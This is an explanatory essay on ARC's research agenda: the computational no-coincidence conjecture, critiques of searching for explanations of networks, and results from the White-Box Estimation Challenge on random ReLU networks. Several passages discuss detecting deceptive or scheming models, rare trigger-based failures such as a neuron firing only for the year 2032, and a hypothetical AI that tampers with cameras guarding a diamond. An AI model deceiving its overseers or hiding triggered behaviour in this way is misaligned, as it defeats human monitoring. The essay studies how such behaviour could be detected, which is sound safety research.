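All these proposals assume that there is structure to find whenever a naive estimate fails. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave the name "no-coincidence principle" to the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. A proof may be very long or may not exist, but ARC expects a much shorter heuristic explanation. For a trained network, the coincidence would be an average output many standard deviations from what a good estimator for random networks predicts.

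ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns one version of this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose output determines their input. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence for a circuit that behaves like a random function. With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The probability of there being none is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or one in $10^{445}$.

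The conjecture is that some fast algorithm $V$ for checking advice about circuits meets two conditions. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept. Without the second condition, $V$ could accept everything. If $V$ had to be right about every circuit, the advice would amount to a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that short proofs always exist for statements of this kind. The conjecture allows mistakes on 1% of random circuits, so the advice can be an explanation that falls short of proof.

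The conjecture remains unproved. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, reports that in experiments with small circuits that had the property, the structure responsible was obvious. This is only mild support, since structure is easier to spot in a small circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, which makes it easier to refute and more useful if true.

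ARC accepts that some surprising facts have no explanation. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are about 1,000 of these, so around ten should occur by luck, and nobody should look for reasons behind them. The principle applies when coincidences happen much more often than expected by chance. Hilton also says that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if property $P$ turned out to be common among random circuits, because $P$ would then no longer be a coincidence.

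Even a proof of the conjecture would leave a large gap. It would show that the advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. Advice of polynomial length could also be as long as the tenth power of the circuit's size, while the matching sampling principle limits it to a constant multiple of the network's size. Finally, accepting or rejecting one extreme property is much easier than estimating an average to within sampling error.

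### The cost of finding advice

ARC has long seen the search for explanations as the weak point of its plan. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC's early statement of the problem, called this search the natural candidate for the main technical risk because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be tractable.

Christiano makes a similar judgement in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

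His argument for optimism comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians could take as long as they needed, and some explanations came decades after the discovery. The "train and explain" principle instead requires the explanation to keep up with training to within a constant factor. ARC's experience with the AlgZoo networks is not encouraging, although people did the searching there and an automatic search might behave differently.

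### What counts as explained

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi doubts that an automatic search could determine what needs explaining. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. His main example is that GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact about its data. But if it can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

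He also worried that the search might find theories the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards simple explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it found anything relevant to deception.

One commenter replied that gradient descent overcomes the same difficulty, since it somehow memorises some facts and compresses others without anyone specifying which. An explanation trained in parallel might divide its capacity in the same way. Matolcsi answered that training only has to use capacity on what improves performance, whereas an explanation has to cover scheming reliably even if that doesn't help predict performance. He didn't see what would make it do that. This seems a fair objection to any search that rewards only predictions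 of performance.

ARC's position has since changed. A 2026 reply below Matolcsi's essay, evidently by Christiano, says that everything that follows from the network's own computation now needs an explanation, and that only facts about an unknown input distribution may count as brute regularities. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC would have accepted the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it wants an estimator to work out how much losing the queen reduces a model's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games.

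The reply also drops the idea of choosing what to explain. The advice should cover all the structure the model has learned, while the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computing time on a question. For a trillion-parameter model, ARC hopes that a single explanation of about the same size would be enough for typical questions. A question that takes $n$ bits to specify might need another $n$ bits of advice. That seems manageable for general questions, such as how often a model causes a catastrophe on ordinary inputs, but it is more of a problem for a question about one particular trigger, since someone would have to find the extra advice after training.

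These answers are clearer than the position Matolcsi criticised, and easier to test. If ARC fails to explain a network that sorts Gaussian numbers, it can no longer blame the failure on an unexplained regularity in the data. But the answers also make the task harder, because an explanation may no longer leave out any part of the computation. Even according to the reply, the agenda now looks much more ambitious.

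The explanation still needs a way to choose which facts about the data to accept. According to the reply, it should learn whatever facts about the environment it needs to predict the model's training loss, and prefer simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses shouldn't adopt that claim as a fact about the data. ARC has not tested this and doesn't plan to concentrate on it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. A member of ARC had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the issue, since any model that poses an alignment problem will have learned from real data.

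Matolcsi raises a related problem with explanations that refer to goals. People explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that competent staff want to keep them stocked, without knowing how the food got there. Similarly, one could explain why cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI guarding it is competent and wants them to show one. That explanation fits an AI that tampers with the cameras as well as it fits one that protects the diamond. The same problem arises if the AI delegates the job to people or to another AI. The 2026 reply agrees that ARC's methods would offer no guarantee about AI systems that an aligned AI later builds.

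Most of this debate concerns hypothetical algorithms, because ARC has no complete example to argue from. Winer wrote in 2026 that, for finding structure in a network and using it as advice, "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks good toy examples would help a lot, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

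## Are random networks a useful place to start?

ARC wants to explain trained models, but its main theorem and its public contest, the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, are about random, untrained networks. Some contestants would have preferred trained ones. The contest now provides evidence from outside ARC about which methods work on random networks and whether they could still work after training.

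### The base case

ARC plans to find good estimators for random networks first, then work out how to adapt them at each step of training. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case.

Random networks are the plan's base case, because a network is random before training starts. An estimator that has to work throughout training must therefore work on random networks first. Failure there would count heavily against the plan, but the rest of the plan would still be untested if the estimator succeeded.

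In the comments on the contest's announcement, a participant said that trained MLPs would be much more motivating, since different techniques should apply to them, and asked for a second leaderboard. ARC agreed that trained models are the real goal, but argued that a trained network still contains all the complexity of a random one, along with much richer structure. Researchers who study how a trained network works often explain part of a behaviour, then find that the rest is a mess and can't tell whether the mess matters. With a method that already handles random networks, they could start from a network they understand and check whether the method still works as training adds structure. ARC added that if no good algorithm exists even for random networks, it wants to find out soon and give up.

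This picture of a trained network fits the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier better than it fits LLaMA-3-8B, where the random-looking part of the weights contained learned information. The neurons that ARC couldn't explain in its 432-parameter network presumably also contribute a lot to finding the right answer. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the unexplained part of a trained network would look Gaussian, and asked whether ARC would treat it as Gaussian anyway.

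Random networks also make mistakes in an algorithm easy to see. Wu and colleagues could tell that the textbook form of cumulant propagation needed adjusting because they knew from theory how fast its error should shrink with width, and they had sampling as a demanding baseline. On a trained network, it would have been hard to tell a flaw in the algorithm from an effect of training.

### Random networks as a null model

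A good estimator for random networks could also help detect structure in trained ones. Suppose its typical error on random networks of some architecture is 0.001, and sampling shows that a trained network's average output is 0.05 away from the estimate. A gap 50 times the typical error would almost never happen by chance, so training must have created structure that the estimator doesn't account for. This reasoning applies ARC's no-coincidence principle to a trained network.

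The gap would show that there is structure, but not what it is or whether it is dangerous. The absence of a gap would show even less. If a network's output is 0 on safe inputs and 1 on catastrophic ones, a failure on one input in a billion raises the average by only 0.000000001, which is too little to detect with an error of 0.001. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding structure to include in the advice than for finding rare failures directly.

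John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes wide random networks as an alternative to the random reversible circuits in ARC's conjecture. For this purpose, a network's outputs on different inputs should be nearly independent, as they would be for a random function. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this holds for wide random networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't unless one subtracts a constant from it.

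The problem with ReLU gets worse with depth. In a wide random ReLU network, the activations for two unrelated inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.68 after four and over 0.95 after 32. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.) A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input. A trained classifier can't behave like this, because it must give different outputs for different classes.

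Comparing a deep trained network with a typical random one would mostly show that the trained network's output depends on its input. ARC's proposed comparison is more informative because its estimator uses the trained weights, so a remaining gap suggests dependence that the estimator doesn't track.

### The inductive step

In many proofs by induction, the base case is trivial and all the difficulty is in the inductive step, from each case to the next. ARC's base case is a substantial problem, but solving it wouldn't make the inductive step any easier. The update rule would also have to be very reliable. If it left out one important dependence in every 1,000 gradient steps, the advice would be missing 100 of them after 100,000 steps.

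A participant asked ARC what knowledge its bet was based on. ARC mainly cited examples in which the matching sampling principle appears to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning. But the solved examples all involve random objects, so they are evidence about the base case. The participant had asked about adapting the methods to training, for which ARC has no comparable examples.

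The base case is also unfinished, since deep or narrow random networks remain unsolved. This may matter less for large models, which can be wide relative to their depth. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its ratio of depth to width is only 1/64 even if each layer counts twice, once for attention and once for its MLP. ARC's methods work well on random MLPs with that ratio, at least with 4 layers and width 256. Transformers are much more complicated than MLPs, so this only suggests that their depth alone need not rule the methods out.

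Critics can also argue that work on trained networks would test the relevant difficulty sooner. As described earlier, Hilton objects that entrants in a contest on trained MLPs could fit predictive formulas in advance. One participant agreed, having already built a transformer that extracts memorised strings from an MLP's weights faster than sampling does. However, the existing contest has a version of this problem too, because entrants may train their estimators offline on as much sampled data as they like, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

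Hilton's objection also applies only to public contests. ARC can study trained networks privately without rewarding anyone for fitting formulas, and it has done so with the AlgZoo models. Its lack of success there is some reason to start with something simpler, although those models are very narrow.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In the contest that AIcrowd runs with ARC, each entrant's program estimates the average activations in the last layer of a random ReLU network. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget that the program used, so lower is better. In Phase 1, a program that used less than a tenth of the budget was scored as if it had used a tenth. Doubling the compute used for sampling halves its mean squared error, so above that minimum, the number of samples hardly affects the score.

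The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers and width 256. Phase 1 kept that width but increased the depth to 32 layers and quadrupled the budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 uses 16 layers of width 1,024 and a still larger budget. Each round's budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

Which methods did well depended heavily on network depth. ARC reported that the best warm-up entries appeared to be variants of its own $K=3$ algorithm, combined with learned networks that used the cumulant estimates as inputs. On the deeper networks of Phase 1, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, although ARC had expected these networks to favour methods with a more sophisticated mechanistic analysis.

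The Phase 1 results are still provisional. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was re-running selected entries, and a participant later posted that winners would be announced on 15 November. In a 2026 forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, AIcrowd said that prizes depend only on this re-run, which uses newly generated networks. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the final public rescoring removed two entries with errors lower than any published technique could explain.

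Plain sampling scores about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ on the Phase 1 networks. Several of the best entries with published methods score about $1\times10^{-7}$, and most of these use the same set of carefully spaced inputs. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) explains the approach in detail.

1. A ReLU network without biases (constants added to a neuron's input) has a scaling symmetry. Doubling the input doubles the output. The length and direction of a Gaussian input are independent, so the average output is the average length, about 15.98 at width 256, times the average output over inputs of length 1.
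2. The program tests directions in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$, which cancels part of the error exactly. Together with the scaling symmetry, this reduces the variance per input by a factor of 1.45.
3. The directions come from a set of 66,048 points whose average is exact for every polynomial of degree up to five. This reduces the variance by a further factor of 1.57.
4. Formulas give the exact means after the first layer and the exact variances of the inputs to the second layer's neurons, and the program corrects its samples to match them.
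5. In later layers, the program runs 1,344 of the inputs through the full network and uses them to decide which neurons to skip for the rest. It also uses a fast algorithm for multiplying matrices.

On 100 new networks, the entry's result was about six times better than plain sampling. Roughly half of the gain (on a multiplicative scale) came from more accurate averages and half from arithmetic that used less compute. The same entry scored about 20% better on the public leaderboard than on the new networks. The team attributes such differences mostly to luck, because entrants who submit many versions and keep the best tend to pick one that suits the public networks.

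The same team also ran ARC's cumulant propagation at the Phase 1 size. The last column below is calculated from their measurement of the variance of a single run.

| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget used | Plain sampling's error at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation, $K=2$ | $6.8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.8% | $8.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Cumulant propagation, $K=3$ | $7.2\times10^{-6}$ | 304% | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
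| The team's contest entry | $2.6\times10^{-7}$ | 41% | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |

At $K=2$, cumulant propagation is slightly better than sampling for the same compute, but it uses only about 1% of the budget and can't make use of the rest. At $K=3$, it is far worse than sampling. The compute it took suggests that the team ran the version with uncompressed tables of cumulants. That would explain why another contestant found ARC's own $K=3$ code slightly better than sampling at this depth.

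The census describes a more promising mechanistic entry from Team Puffi. The method keeps the $K=3$ calculation and adds a compressed version of the fourth cumulants, which it rebuilds at every layer from at most four patterns of variation. In the team's tests, its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of $K=3$ and 48% lower than that of the full $K=4$ calculation, which takes about 200 times as much compute. So ARC was right that its methods had a lot of room for improvement. But the entry's score was about two and a half times worse than plain sampling's.

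Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested how much a Gaussian estimator could gain from better means and covariances by giving it the true values at every layer, which no real entry could know. The estimator scored $5.5\times10^{-8}$, less than twice as good as Team Puffi's best sampling entry. So even random networks are far enough from Gaussian at this depth to matter, and a method that tracks only means and covariances has limited room to improve.

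Phase 2 should be a fairer test of cumulant methods. In Wu and colleagues' conjectured error bound, the factor $(L/n)^K$ at $K=3$ falls from 1/512 in Phase 1 to about 1/262,000 in Phase 2. Plain sampling with the full budget has an error of about 1/65,000 of the output's variance in both phases. The bound includes an unknown constant, but it suggests that $K=3$ could beat plain sampling in Phase 2 if the calculation fits within the budget.

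The special set of inputs is also less useful for the wider networks. At width 1,024, the complete set has about 1.05 million points, 16 times as many as the budget allows in ordinary runs, and using only part of it loses some of the benefit. At width 256, skibidi toilet found that keeping three quarters of the set raised the error by 44%, when the smaller number of points alone would have raised it by 33%. If sampling still wins by a wide margin in Phase 2, the choice of network will be a less plausible explanation.

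### Which techniques would survive training?

| Technique | Is it valid for trained weights? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Separating length from direction | Yes | No biases, and input length independent of direction |
| Testing opposite inputs in pairs | Yes | Inputs symmetric around zero |
| Spreading inputs evenly | Yes, but the gain may change | Gaussian inputs |
| Exact statistics for the first two layers | Yes | Gaussian inputs |
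| Skipping neurons that rarely switch on | Only as an approximation | Those neurons must have little effect |
| Dropping high-order cumulants | No general guarantee | Those cumulants must have little effect |
| Corrections fitted to random networks | No general guarantee | Errors must resemble those on random networks |

The scaling symmetry holds for any weights, but biases break it. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs 0 when $x=1$ and 1 when $x=2$, so doubling its input doesn't double its output. Many trained networks have biases or layers that rescale their activations, and those layers also break the symmetry. Real data cause another problem because the length of an input usually isn't independent of its direction. For example, pictures taken at night are darker than pictures taken in daylight and also show different things.

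Estimates from the evenly spread inputs remain exact for polynomials up to degree five, whatever the weights, but training can change how much of a network's output such polynomials describe. Training also gives a network preferred directions, which a random network lacks, so the inputs could line up with it systematically. Rotating the whole set of inputs at random would remove any systematic bias.

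Skipping neurons is the most worrying of these techniques for safety. The program by skibidi toilet drops neurons that switch on for no more than about 5 of the 1,344 test inputs, and replaces them with a rough correction for their average effect. A neuron that switches on only when the input suggests the year is 2032, as in Hilton's example, would look like one of these. Even in random networks, a few neurons that seldom switch on can have a large effect on later layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that when a contestant called ely2sh raised the threshold to 16 of 1,024 test inputs, the error doubled, although this removed only about 7% more of the network's width.

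Corrections fitted on random networks are the most clearly at risk of failing to transfer to trained ones. Team Puffi fitted the coefficients of their mechanistic method on 160 random networks. The coefficients could be refitted on trained networks, but different training tasks might need different ones. Fitting also doesn't fully solve the problem on random networks. Team skibidi toilet trained a model on 400 random networks to correct the Gaussian estimate. The model explained 61% of the variation in the error on new networks, but the team calculated that it would need to explain about 98% to reduce their sampling entry's error by even a tenth.

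The techniques most likely to work on trained networks are mostly refinements of sampling. That isn't much evidence for ARC's approach, because sampling already works on trained networks and still handles rare failures poorly. skibidi toilet says that the set of inputs should carry over to trained networks, but that the gains would need to be measured again and the average would no longer be the interesting quantity to estimate.

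ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, with a preference for mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code. This prize may lead to more useful ideas than the leaderboard does. But the entries still run only on random networks, so a mechanistic idea could win even if it depends completely on random weights.

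One of ARC's own ideas may be more likely to work on trained networks. According to the AIcrowd summary, activations in deep random networks vary mostly along a few directions, and ARC is trying to spend more compute on those directions. Trained layers often concentrate their variance too, so a method that does this well might also help with them. But it can't ignore the other directions. When skibidi toilet kept only 64 of the 256 directions in its sampled activations, the error rose 39,000-fold.

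At the same event, ARC said cumulant methods would probably beat evenly spread sampling (quasi-Monte Carlo) in the long run. The Phase 1 results do not support this at 32 layers and width 256, but the warm-up results and the benchmarks by Wu and colleagues suggest it could be true for shallower or wider networks.

### What would count as failure?

ARC's researchers have described some signs that would make them doubt the programme. Winer's "huge red flag" would be a continued failure to find toy examples of turning structure into advice. This concerns the inductive step, so even complete success in the contest would not remove that doubt.

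In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10% chance to the most ambitious goals: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. These goals all concern trained models, so better estimates for random networks would count only as a means to them.

He also puts the chance that explanations are tractable to find below 50%. He still defends the bet, partly as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. If they do, he expects people to have months or years to find an alternative, under chaotic conditions, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to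 19.6%. A bet with such low odds can still be worth making, but his numbers are personal judgements rather than experimental results.

Christiano also wrote in August 2026 that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. He calls the bet specific and falsifiable, but neither he nor Winer names a particular result that would end it. Losing the contest wouldn't be enough, since better mechanistic algorithms might still exist, and a win would provide little evidence about training.

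A more useful test would extend the experiment suggested earlier, on wide MLPs trained on Gaussian inputs. It would give the estimator advice that takes little compute to update, then check whether the estimator keeps matching sampling as the network learns. ARC could run this test without first solving deep or narrow random networks, because its methods already beat sampling on wide, shallow ones. The base-case argument therefore justifies the work ARC has done on random networks better than it justifies waiting for a complete theory of them before studying training.
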